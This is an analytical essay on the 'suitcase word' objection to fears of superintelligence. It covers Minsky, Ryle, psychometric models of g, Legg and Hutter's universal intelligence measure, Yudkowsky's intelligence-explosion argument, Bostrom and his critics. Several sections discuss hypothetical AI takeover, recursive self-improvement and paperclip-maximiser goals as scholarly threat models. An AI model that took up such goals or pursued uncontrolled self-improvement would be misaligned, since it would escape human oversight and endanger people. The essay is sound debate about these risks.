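# Is intelligence one quantity? The "suitcase word" objection to fears of superintelligence, and the replies to it

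## What the objection claims, and what "interchangeable capabilities" could mean

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly define a superintelligence as a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all the cognitive fields that matter. Some AI researchers and philosophers fear that people will build one whose goals conflict with human interests, and that nobody will be able to stop it, even if it drives humanity to extinction. They usually argue that AI systems are becoming more intelligent, and that a system with enough intelligence could do almost anything that intelligence can achieve, whether in science, persuasion or strategy.

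Since the mid-2010s, a number of engineers, psychologists and essayists have answered that this talk of "more intelligent" is based on a mistake about the word. They say "intelligence" is one name for many different abilities, so a program that gets better at chess has not moved up a scale that ends in an all-powerful mind. Critics often call intelligence a "suitcase word", a term they borrow from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), one of the founders of AI research. Others say the fear is based on a "category error", a term that goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976).

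The objection is attractive partly because it does not depend on a forecast. If what people fear was never a coherent possibility, it does not matter how fast the technology advances. But the objection requires a long inference from a fact about a word to a conclusion about what machines will be able to do.

### Minsky's suitcases and Ryle's university

Minsky wanted to build thinking machines, and he thought that everyday words for the mind got in the way. In *Consciousness is a Big Suitcase* (1998), a conversation with John Brockman, he described words such as "consciousness", "learning" and "memory" as jumbles of different ideas. He said that people pack whatever they cannot yet explain into such a word, then treat it as a single thing with no parts to examine. Minsky guessed that "consciousness" covers some 40 or 50 mechanisms.

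Minsky worked the idea out in his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006). In a draft of its fourth chapter, *Part IV. Consciousness* (2005), he describes a woman called Joan who hears a car when she is partway across a street. She hesitates, sprints, and later thinks about her injured knee and what her friends would have thought if it had failed. Minsky lists what she did under 27 headings, rather than asking how conscious she was: she recognised a sound, imagined more than one future, chose between them, worried about being late, used a model of herself, and so on. He thinks each item needs its own explanation, and that it is safer to guess that each has its own machinery in the brain than that they all come from one source. He remarks in passing that "intelligence" is the same sort of word as "consciousness".

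The part about separate machinery is a guess about brains, which evidence could overturn and which can't be settled by analyzing the word. Minsky also had a theory of why a jumble feels like one thing. Suppose a brain contains a detector that responds when four processes run at once: the use of recent memories, step-by-step thinking, symbolic description, and models of oneself. The owner of that brain may come to believe in a "consciousness-thing" that causes all four. The detector tracks something real, since the four processes do occur together, but the owner is wrong to add a cause.

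Minsky did not draw the conclusion that sceptics of superintelligence draw from his term. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he wrote that human thought has many ingredients and that every machine so far lacked dozens or hundreds of them. He treated the missing ingredients as work to do, and expected that once engineers knew what to build, they would make "mind-children" that could think a million times faster than people. He answered the question in his title with a yes. The prologue of his earlier book, *The Society of Mind* (1986), likewise describes a mind as many small processes, each mindless by itself, that produce true intelligence when they combine in the right ways. Faster hardware would speed up every process in such a society at once, so even separate mechanisms can share an input that improves all of them.

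In *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked the doctrine that the mind is a second, ghostly thing inside the body. To illustrate the error, he imagined a foreigner who tours the colleges, libraries, museums and offices of Oxford and then asks where the University is. The University is the way the places he has already seen fit together, but he expects it to be one more institution beside them. A child makes the same mistake if he watches the battalions of a division march past and then asks when the division will appear.

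Applied to AI, the analogy goes roughly like this. Someone watches a system translate, prove theorems and plan a route, then asks how much intelligence it has besides. A follower of Ryle would answer that there is no further ability to find. This is a fair warning, but a limited one. Ryle never suggested that Oxford does not exist or cannot grow, and he insisted that he was not denying mental processes, among which he counted long division and making a joke. His cricket example is even more awkward for the critics. A newcomer sees who bowls, bats and fields, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do all these jobs, rather than a separate job. Yet a side can have more or less of it, and more of it would show in both the bowling and the fielding. If intelligence resembled team spirit, it could rise across all of a system's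 abilities without being an extra one.

It is also unclear what counts as a category mistake. Ryle coined the term, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Category Mistakes*, philosophers still lack a satisfactory definition of it. They work from examples such as "the number two is blue", which sounds wrong in a way that a plain falsehood does not. According to the same entry, it is not entirely clear how Ryle's own argument against the "ghost in the machine" relates to such examples. "This program is more intelligent than that one" does not sound wrong in the way those examples do. People say it and argue about it without feeling that they are talking nonsense. A critic who calls it a category error therefore needs to support the charge with a factual argument about how abilities are related.

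### The objection in four steps

Critics seldom lay their reasoning out line by line. In steps, it runs:

1. The word "intelligence" names many different abilities.
2. No common quantity underlies those abilities.
3. So gains in narrow systems, which people build or train for one kind of task, are not gains in a general power.
4. So the fear of an all-powerful agent rests on a confusion.

Even people who measure intelligence for a living hardly dispute step 1. The leading model in the study of mental tests is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes it as arranging human cognition in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as memory and processing speed above them, and a general factor, *g*, at the top. Psychologists extract *g* from the positive correlations between people's scores on different tests.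 The theory therefore agrees fully with step 1 but at least appears to contradict step 2, which the number of abilities alone cannot establish.

The move to step 3 also has a gap. Even if no common quantity exists, practice at one task might still improve another, and a system with one great strength might use it to make up for its weaknesses or to acquire what it lacks. The objection needs a premise that rules out these possibilities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks came close to supplying one in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, where he called "learning" a suitcase word and warned that a machine's performance on one task is no guide to whether it has the wider competence of a person who performed as well. That premise is about the machines of a given period, so it has to be checked again as machines change.

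Step 4 also assumes that the fear requires a general power. A superintelligence is usually defined as something that beats the best humans in nearly every field that matters. This definition compares abilities field by field, so it would make sense even if the abilities had nothing in common. Nor does the fear require an "all-powerful" agent, since an agent could have many limits and still be more than people can handle.

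### Vague, unreal, or impossible to build

Critics who call intelligence a "suitcase word" often conflate the claims that the word is vague, that the thing it names does not exist, and that nobody could build it. These claims can be true or false separately. The word "heap" is vague because nobody can say how many grains of sand make one, but heaps exist and a child can make one. Physicists can say exactly what a perpetual-motion machine would be, even though none can exist.

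The charge of vagueness is the easiest to answer, because it requires only a definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) complained that the criteria for artificial general intelligence (AGI) keep shifting and that the ambiguity feeds unproductive debates. They proposed to reserve the term for a system at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They test this in ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts rival definitions of AGI into families, rates this kind of definition highly for naming its comparison group exactly, but notes that it leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. Minsky warned that strict definitions of words about the mind can make matters worse until people have the right ideas about what they are defining.

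A precise score is not evidence that one thing lies behind it. Ryle's Average Taxpayer illustrates this, since nobody could ever meet him, yet statisticians can compute his income to the penny. They could average ten unrelated skills as easily as ten expressions of a single capacity, so a good definition of AGI does not settle whether a single capacity exists. But a quantity constructed from many separate facts can still track something with large effects. If the Average Taxpayer's income doubled, for example, the effect on public finances would be noticeable.

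Whether anyone can build the thing is an engineering question, and the charges of vagueness and non-existence don't settle it. People establish new universities even though a university is not an extra building on its campus. If intelligence is not one quantity, a builder may have to proceed piece by piece, as Minsky expected, with more work and more chances to fail. That could matter a great deal for timing, but it doesn't show that the work can't be finished. In the numbered argument, the charge of vagueness belongs to step 1 and the charge of non-existence to step 2. Impossibility appears in none of the four steps, though it is easy to read into the last one.

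### Four meanings of "interchangeable"

Goods are fungible when any unit will do as well as any other, as with banknotes or barrels of the same grade of oil. Much of the dispute over AI depends on whether capabilities are fungible, where a capability is the ability to do a given kind of task at a given level. But people use "fungible" for four different relations between capabilities, and evidence for one may not support another.

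*Co-movement* means that systems which score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. This bears on step 2 because a common quantity would produce this pattern, but other things would too. For example, houses with large kitchens tend to have large bathrooms because the size of both depends on the owner's budget, but enlarging the kitchen doesn't enlarge the bathroom. Similarly, AI developers who use more computing power and data for each new model could raise many scores at once without gains in any one ability causing gains in the others.

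For one ability to affect another, there must be *transfer*, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on a different kind. Learning Spanish, for example, makes Italian easier. Since this is a causal claim, the natural test is to train a system on one kind of task and measure its performance on another. Transfer bears on step 3 because if training on computer code made a system better at legal reasoning, a gain in a narrow skill would be, to that extent, a gain in something wider.

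*Substitution* means that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, without changing either ability. A slow tennis player can win by placing the ball well, even though this makes her no faster. Substitution again bears on step 3, because a lopsided improvement may still let the system get more done. It also bears on step 4, because it helps determine how lopsided a dangerous system could be.

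Capabilities could also be interchangeable through *conversion*, the use of one capability to build or acquire another. For example, a machinist who cannot sew could build a sewing machine. Unlike transfer, conversion takes a separate project, which requires time and materials and may fail. In AI, people argue about whether a system skilled at AI research could produce a second system that can drive. Conversion bears on the move from step 3 to step 4. Even if a critic is right that capabilities do not move together, transfer or compensate for one another, a narrow system that is strong in the right area could still lead to a very broad set of abilities.

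### An engine with four efficiencies

A car engine shows how parts can be interchangeable in one respect and not in another. The example is an illustration and comes from none of the critics, though the psychologist Steven Pinker has drawn his own comparison between intelligence and horsepower. Suppose that 98% of the energy in the fuel turns into heat when it burns, and that 40% of the heat becomes work on the pistons. Pumping gases in and out leaves 85% of that work, and friction leaves 90% of the remainder. The efficiency of the whole is the product:

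0.98 × 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.30

Increasing any one factor by a tenth also increases the product by a tenth, from 0.30 to 0.33. Engineers therefore get the same gain from reducing friction as from improving combustion, if each change raises its factor by the same proportion.

But no factor can exceed 1, so the first, already at 0.98, cannot rise by a tenth. Improving the third can raise the engine from 0.30 to 0.35 at most. Improving the first, third and fourth together can raise it only to 0.40, the value of the second factor. Gains of equal absolute size are not interchangeable either. Adding ten percentage points to the second factor raises the whole to about 0.375, while adding ten to the third raises it to about 0.335.

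How much of this applies to AI depends on whether the capabilities in question have ceilings, and how near those ceilings are. Spelling has one, since nobody can do better than spelling every word correctly. Nobody has found a ceiling for proving theorems or persuading people, though one may exist.

### The generalised mean

Multiplication is only one way in which parts can combine. Mathematicians have a formula, the generalised mean, that covers a whole range of ways. Let c_i be a system's score on capability number i, and let p be a number that fixes how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Then:

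M = (average of c_i^p)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. The engine example fits this case, apart from its ceilings. As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest score.

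Suppose two equally weighted skills both start at 1, so M is 1 for any value of p. One then rises to 100 while the other stays at 1.

| Value of p | M | What this assumes about the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | Each skill makes its own contribution, and the contributions add up. A car that drives for an hour at 100 km/h and for an hour at 1 km/h averages 50.5 km/h. |
| near 0 | 10 | The contributions multiply. A field of 100 metres by 1 metre has the same area as a square with sides of 10 metres. |
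| −1 | 1.98 | The work passes through both skills in turn, and the slow stage takes up nearly all the time. A car that drives one kilometre at 100 km/h and the next at 1 km/h averages 1.98 km/h. |
| towards minus infinity (the minimum) | 1 | Nothing moves faster than its weakest part. A convoy sails at the speed of its slowest ship. |

The sign of p matters more than the table suggests, because it determines whether M has a ceiling. If p is 0 or more, M grows without limit as the improved skill does, although at p = 0 the skill has to reach 10,000 before M reaches 100. If p is below 0, the improved skill drops out of the average as it grows, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. M can then never pass (1/2)^(1/p), which is 2 at p = −1 and 4 at p = −0.5. A critic who holds that no degree of brilliance in one field can make a system powerful overall in effect asserts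 that p is negative for the results that count, or that the skills have ceilings like those of the engine. Someone who fears a runaway specialist has to deny both or appeal to conversion.

When all the scores are equal, M has the same value for every p. So if capabilities rose closely together, it would matter much less how far one can substitute for another. The exponent matters for systems with a jagged profile, which get superhuman results on some tasks and fail at others that look similar or easier. The formula also needs weights, and it needs scores on a common scale. There is no obvious way to convert between a chess rating and a reading speed, and a critic can fairly say that whoever picks a conversion has assumed part of the answer.

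Fourati applied the formula to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). With p = 1, the results are 27% and 58%. With p near 0, they fall to 0% and 16%, and at p = −1 both round to zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, illustrates the complaint behind this calculation with a system that scores 90% on processing speed and zero on storing long-term memories. The system gets nine points out of a hundred for its speed, and he doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent.

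The score does fall sharply between p = 1 and p = 0, but the low figures should be read with some caution because the size of the drop depends on a constant unrelated to the model. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Because that number is one of ten factors, making it 10,000 times larger would multiply the result by the tenth root of 10,000, about 2.5, and raise it from 16% to 40%.

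Fourati chooses a range for p because he is asking what deserves to be called general intelligence. He argues for balance because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs durable long-term memory. When the formula is used to assess risk, however, p is determined by the particular task. A research project may stall because it lacks one skill, while a translation agency can send every job to its best translator and ignore the rest.

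Every value of M also describes a system at one moment, with the tools it has then. Reynolds notes that many models with no lasting memory relied on very long context windows (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) or on retrieval from outside stores. He calls this faking persistence. That may be right about the model's own faculties, but a user who gets the remembered fact has little reason to care. Conversion, using one skill to improve another, would change the scores. Under the strictest rule, the minimum, a system with skills at 100 and 1 rates a 1. If the strong skill can raise the weak one to 50, the system would later rate a 50 under the same rule.

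## 1904–2014: how intelligence came to be treated as one quantity

A formula such as the generalised mean turns any list of scores into one number, even if the scores are unrelated. The idea that one quantity lies behind the scores came from psychologists, who found that people's scores are substantially correlated. Computer scientists later defined a single quantity for machines, and the people who warned of superintelligence in the 2000s and 2010s knew both traditions.

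### Spearman's general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's standing in different subjects with their results on simple tests of the senses, such as telling musical pitches apart. Children who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others. Spearman explained the pattern with a model in which a single factor contributes to every score:

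x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here x_i is a person's score on test i, and g is that person's level of the general factor. The loading λ_i is how strongly the score depends on g, and e_i is everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills specific to the test. If all the scores and g have a variance of 1, and the e terms are uncorrelated with g and with each other, then the correlation between tests i and j is λ_i × λ_j.

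Data can contradict the model. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, tests 1 and 2 should correlate at 0.72 and tests 3 and 4 at 0.42, while tests 1 and 3 should correlate at 0.63 and tests 2 and 4 at 0.48. Both 0.72 × 0.42 and 0.63 × 0.48 equal 0.3024. If g is the only thing that connects the tests, the two products must match for any four of them. They don't match when some tests closely resemble each other, as two vocabulary tests do, which is one reason later psychologists put broad abilities between g and the individual tests.

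Statisticians often summarise scores with a related method, principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of the scores that has the largest variance, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Take ten tests, each with a variance of 1, that all correlate with each other at 0.5. The best sum weights them equally and has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The total variance is 10, so this first principal component explains

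(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55%

of it, and the other nine components explain 5% each. If the tests did not correlate at all, the first component would explain only 10%. The share also depends on how many tests there are. At the same correlation of 0.5, three tests would give 67% and a hundred would give 50.5%, so a figure like 55% is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

Spearman thought g was more than a statistic. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he had trouble defining what it measured, but believed it tapped into a kind of "mental energy". The calculation doesn't support this, because the 55% comes from the correlations alone, and they would be the same whatever had caused them.

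### The same correlations without a general factor

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916, using imitation test scores made by throwing dice. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he later called "bonds", that vary independently from person to person, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If there are 1,000 bonds and each score is the sum of 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250 bonds, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5. Ten such tests give the same correlations as before and the same 55%, although this mind has no general factor, only overlapping samples of bonds.

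Thomson's model also produces the matching products, because a test that draws on a fraction p of the bonds behaves, on average, exactly like a test with a loading of √p. In 2009 the statistician David Bartholomew and two colleagues argued that psychologists had neglected the model and should take it up again.

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, which they called mutualism. In their model, abilities begin independent and then help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary gets more out of a lesson in arithmetic, for example, and a child who can reason well guesses more new words from context. The equations resemble those that ecologists use for species that benefit from each other's presence, and they settle at

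x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

where K_i is the level that ability i would reach without help, and M_ij is how much each unit of ability j adds to ability i. Suppose there are ten abilities whose K values are independent and equally variable. A modest M of 0.075 between every pair is then enough to make all the abilities correlate at 0.5.

So at least three different kinds of mind would produce the same table of correlations, but they differ in what happens if a teacher improves one ability. The figures below are calculated from the equations for the ten tests, not measured.

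| Model | Why the scores correlate | Gain on each other test when training adds one point to one test |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's general factor | One factor contributes to all of them | None, unless the training raises g itself |
| Thomson's bonds | The tests draw on overlapping sets of small elements | 0.5, if the training improves all the bonds behind the test equally |
| Mutualism | The abilities help each other to grow | About 0.19 |

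This is why evidence that scores on different tasks rise and fall together doesn't show that practice at one task improves the others. Oddly, the model with a real general factor is the one in which such practice may not help with other tasks at all.

### Gould's charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Factor analysis can describe the same correlations with one general factor or with several factors of equal standing, such as verbal and spatial ability. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone had used several factors in the 1930s. Neither description is mathematically better, so Gould concluded that g could not be a real object in the head.

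Psychometricians pointed out that Thurstone's verbal and spatial factors correlate with each other, and that analysing those correlations brings back a general factor at a higher level. John Carroll, who published a critical review of Gould's book in 1995, had reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and repeatedly found this layered structure. In 2004, the centenary of Spearman's paper, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* reported a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. It added that specific abilities improve forecasts of how people's lives will go, so even supporters of g don't think it contains everything worth knowing about a mind.

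Carroll's answer seems to describe the pattern correctly. But Thomson's bonds would also produce a layered pattern if some tests shared more bonds than others, so the cause can't be inferred from the pattern alone. A critic of superintelligence who claims that no common quantity underlies human abilities is wrong if "quantity" means a number that summarises many scores and predicts others. If it means a single mechanism, the question is open. All this evidence concerns differences between people, whose brains have much the same structure. Separate evidence is needed to show whether AI systems' scores follow a similar pattern, and researchers began to gather it only in the 2020s.

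### A single number for any machine

IQ has another limitation as a model for machine intelligence, which is that it ranks people relative to a group. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure that would apply to a human, a dog or a chatbot, since machines might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and others, and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

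Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. The goal is part of the environment, because the rewards define it.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
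- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Anyone who takes an intelligence test will continue the sequence with 10, though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. They wanted a measure that, on average, gives higher scores to agents that prefer the simpler pattern.

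Legg and Hutter's formula supplies the common scale and the weights that an average of abilities needs. It measures success in each environment as a share of the available reward and gives simpler environments more weight. Perfect performance in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts as much as perfect performance in 1,024 environments of 20 bits each. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores badly because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

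The result is a weighted sum, so an agent can make up for failure in some environments by doing very well in others. The definition also places no limits on how an agent works inside. A very large collection of narrow programs, with a good way of choosing among them, could score as well as a single learning algorithm. Legg and Hutter therefore rebut the claim that "more intelligent" can't have a precise meaning, but they don't show that a single ability produces the score.

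The number depends partly on an arbitrary choice, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter say that this constant is small for reasonable machines. But a translator of only 20 bits could change the weight of an environment by a factor of about a million, and a few bits matter most in the simplest environments, which carry most of the weight. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, for any agent that a computer could run, someone can pick a reference machine that puts it as close to the top of the scale as they like.

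Some critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* matters because anyone who drops the simplicity weights has to choose others, which may change the ranking of agents. It is also hard to build a working test, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) concede this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, though they did build a prototype.

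### Yudkowsky's efficient optimiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to the question because he was worried about risk. In October 2008 he published a blog post whose title, "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization", is his definition of intelligence. He explains the definition at more length in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

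Optimisation is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue steered a chessboard towards positions where it won, even though Garry Kasparov was also trying to win. The term "cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The term "efficient" distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which also works across many domains but takes far longer.

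In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimisation by how small a target the system hits. If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good as the one achieved, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises intelligence as this figure divided by the resources used, or by the optimisation that went into making the system. A commenter noticed that this formula covers "efficient" and "optimization" but has no term for "cross-domain". Critics dispute the cross-domain part, and Yudkowsky's definition describes this breadth without measuring it.

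Yudkowsky makes little use of the definition in the 2013 report. He says that he invented it for other purposes and that it may not suit arguments about an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design better machines. He suggests starting instead with a rough description of intelligence as whatever comes out of brains and lets people play chess, price bonds and work out gravity. He thinks it would hardly matter whether anyone called a machine intelligent if it could build a structure that encloses a star.

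He wants to know the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k = 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. If k had been below 1, the reaction would have died out.

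Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic case in which returns are logarithmic. An AI that invests work w gains log(w), and reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and a w of 1,000, the first two results are 6.908 and 6.915, and later results are barely higher. At the other extreme, an AI improves its own software, obtains more hardware, and gains so much from each round that it far surpasses human researchers. Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion of this kind is plausible, partly because human brains evolved from those of earlier hominids without exponentially more evolution at each step.

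Yudkowsky says he uses the comparison with a reactor only to introduce the mathematics, but it also shows where the suitcase objection applies. A physicist can describe the reactor with one number because neutrons are interchangeable, and any of them may split any uranium atom it meets. Cognitive improvements may not be interchangeable, since a gain in theorem proving might do nothing for chip design. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his scale of positions, from fizzle to explosion, combines several dimensions that could vary independently.

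### Hanson's theory of betterness

The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, thought the argument assumed too much about those dimensions. In a 2011 essay, "The Betterness Explosion", he retold it with "betterness" in place of "intelligence". Suppose someone discovers a grand theory of betterness. He uses it to make himself better, including at improving the theory. After a few rounds he is better at business, at winning elections and at war, and he ends up running the world.

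Hanson expected readers to find this silly, because "better" describes whatever people want more of, and nobody expects one discovery to improve jokes, hair and armies together. He thought "intelligence" was much the same kind of word, meaning mentally better. He compared minds to cities, which have many interdependent parts and which people improve a little at a time because nobody knows enough to redesign the whole.

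Several readers disputed the comparison in the comments. One argued that there could be no general mechanism for betterness, but there might well be mechanisms that support all kinds of intelligent behaviour and that someone could improve. Hanson replied that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be pretty much a theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power. Another reader thought no theory was necessary, because someone with a brain in software could add neurons, see whether the brain ran mazes better, and keep the changes that worked.

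The parody works against the expectation that a single insight will improve every mental skill, but it is weaker against the idea that mental skills share inputs. A better joke and a better army have almost nothing in common, but every mental task that a computer performs uses its processors and memory, and many tasks may use the same learning algorithm. Substituting one word for another can't establish how much of the difference between good and bad AI systems comes from these shared inputs, because that is a factual question.

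Hanson did think that "intelligence" was a meaningful term. In a later post about Bostrom's book, he defined it as average ability across many mental tasks, and said he had always found it plausible that machines would keep taking on more kinds of task. He doubted that one system would improve so suddenly that it overtook everyone else.

### Bostrom's three forms and Fodor's three meanings

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the field-by-field definition of superintelligence that is now common and distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and according to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on the chapter, it does best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality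 superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, just as humans can do things that other animals can't.

Bostrom's forms of superintelligence don't lie on one scale. A thousand clerks and one genius are good for different things, and Bostrom accordingly gives each form a different "direct reach". He argues that their "indirect reach" is the same, because any of the forms could eventually create the others. This argument would hold even if the forms had nothing else in common.

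Other parts of the book do treat intelligence as one variable. In his discussion of how fast an AI might improve, Bostrom sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. If the optimisation power comes from the system itself and is proportional to its intelligence I, while recalcitrance stays constant, then

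dI/dt = cI / R

where c and R are constants, and intelligence grows exponentially.

James Fodor made this the centre of his objection in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018). He argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all cognitive tasks that humans can, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. Fodor then rates how plausible four steps in the argument are under each meaning. The steps refer to "superpowers", Bostrom's name for skills such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation.

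| Step in the argument | Most human cognitive tasks | One measurable quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Very unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Every one of the superpowers | Very likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| A final goal that people would find absurd | Very unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that stay fixed | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

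No column makes all four steps likely, and Fodor considers this fatal, though he grants that the ratings are vague and subjective.

His ratings for goals are the hardest to accept. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Fodor replies that human abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own desires, and that a machine good at these would be most unlikely to go on caring only about paperclips. But being able to discuss a moral argument is different from being moved by it. A commenter on Fodor's post pointed out that many very learned and socially skilled people have had terrible desires. Yudkowsky had also argued that if a machine can work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, its builder can connect those answers to its motors and so make a machine that seeks paperclips.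 Adding a talent for poetry or ethics to such a machine needn't break the connection.

Fodor's argument about self-improvement is stronger. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, he says, there is no single variable to put into Bostrom's equation. If it is one quantity like IQ, a machine could have a lot of it and still be bad at designing AI. Yet the same commenter called the single quantity a "red herring", because an AI could improve on several variables at once. A small example supports this. Suppose that chip design, c, and programming, s, are separate skills, and that each improves only through the other: dc/dt = s and ds/dt = c. If both start at 1, both grow exponentially, at exactly the same rate as a single quantity whose growth rate equals its size.

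MIRI's staff did not insist that intelligence be measured on a single scale. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as one-dimensional, and MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that any overall score for Deep Blue or Google Maps would hide important skills and deficits. It added that there was no obvious reason to expect even a number as informative as g to emerge for AI systems.

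The example of the two skills works only if each skill can improve the other. Suppose that progress in chip design also requires physical experiments, that the weaker of the two skills limits the rate of progress, and that the machine can't speed up the experiments. If the skill at experiments stays at 1, chip design grows by the same amount each year, and there is no explosion. Fodor raises this possibility when he says that the abilities behind AI design may each need improvement, in the right balance. So Bostrom can give up the single scale and still argue for rapid growth, but only if AI systems can improve every skill that would otherwise limit their research.

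## 2015–2018: critics argue that intelligence has many dimensions

Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's single scale several years before Fodor did. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015, Davis (2014) predicted that Bostrom would defend his equations as simplifications, but thought the argument depended on them. Processing speed and memory can grow enormously, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Davis thought that without a single quantity that grows, there is much less reason to expect a quick leap from human intelligence to something far beyond it.

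MIRI replied that Bostrom considers the single dimension inessential and mentions that a system's abilities could instead be drawn as a surface in a space of many dimensions. It recommended the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which makes no appeal to "intelligence". Chalmers supposes that people can build systems that program better than people do, that those systems can build better programmers in turn, and that programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities. If so, the reasoning abilities should also grow explosively unless something interferes. But a correlation may not be enough for this, as Spearman's model shows. MIRI listed among the questions that matter whether the other abilities would keep up with a runaway skill at programming or lag far behind.

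### Profiles instead of a ladder

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, published the essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium, in 2017. His main point is that intelligence has many dimensions. He thinks the fear of an AI takeover rests on five assumptions that have no evidence behind them, and he answers each with a counter-claim.

| What Kelly thinks the fear assumes | His counter-claim |
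|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AI will become general-purpose, as human minds are | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to copy human thought in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
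| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Progress needs other things besides intelligence |

To support the first counter-claim, Kelly asks readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. He says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking, because animals think in different ways. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but doubts that one system will exceed them in all. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

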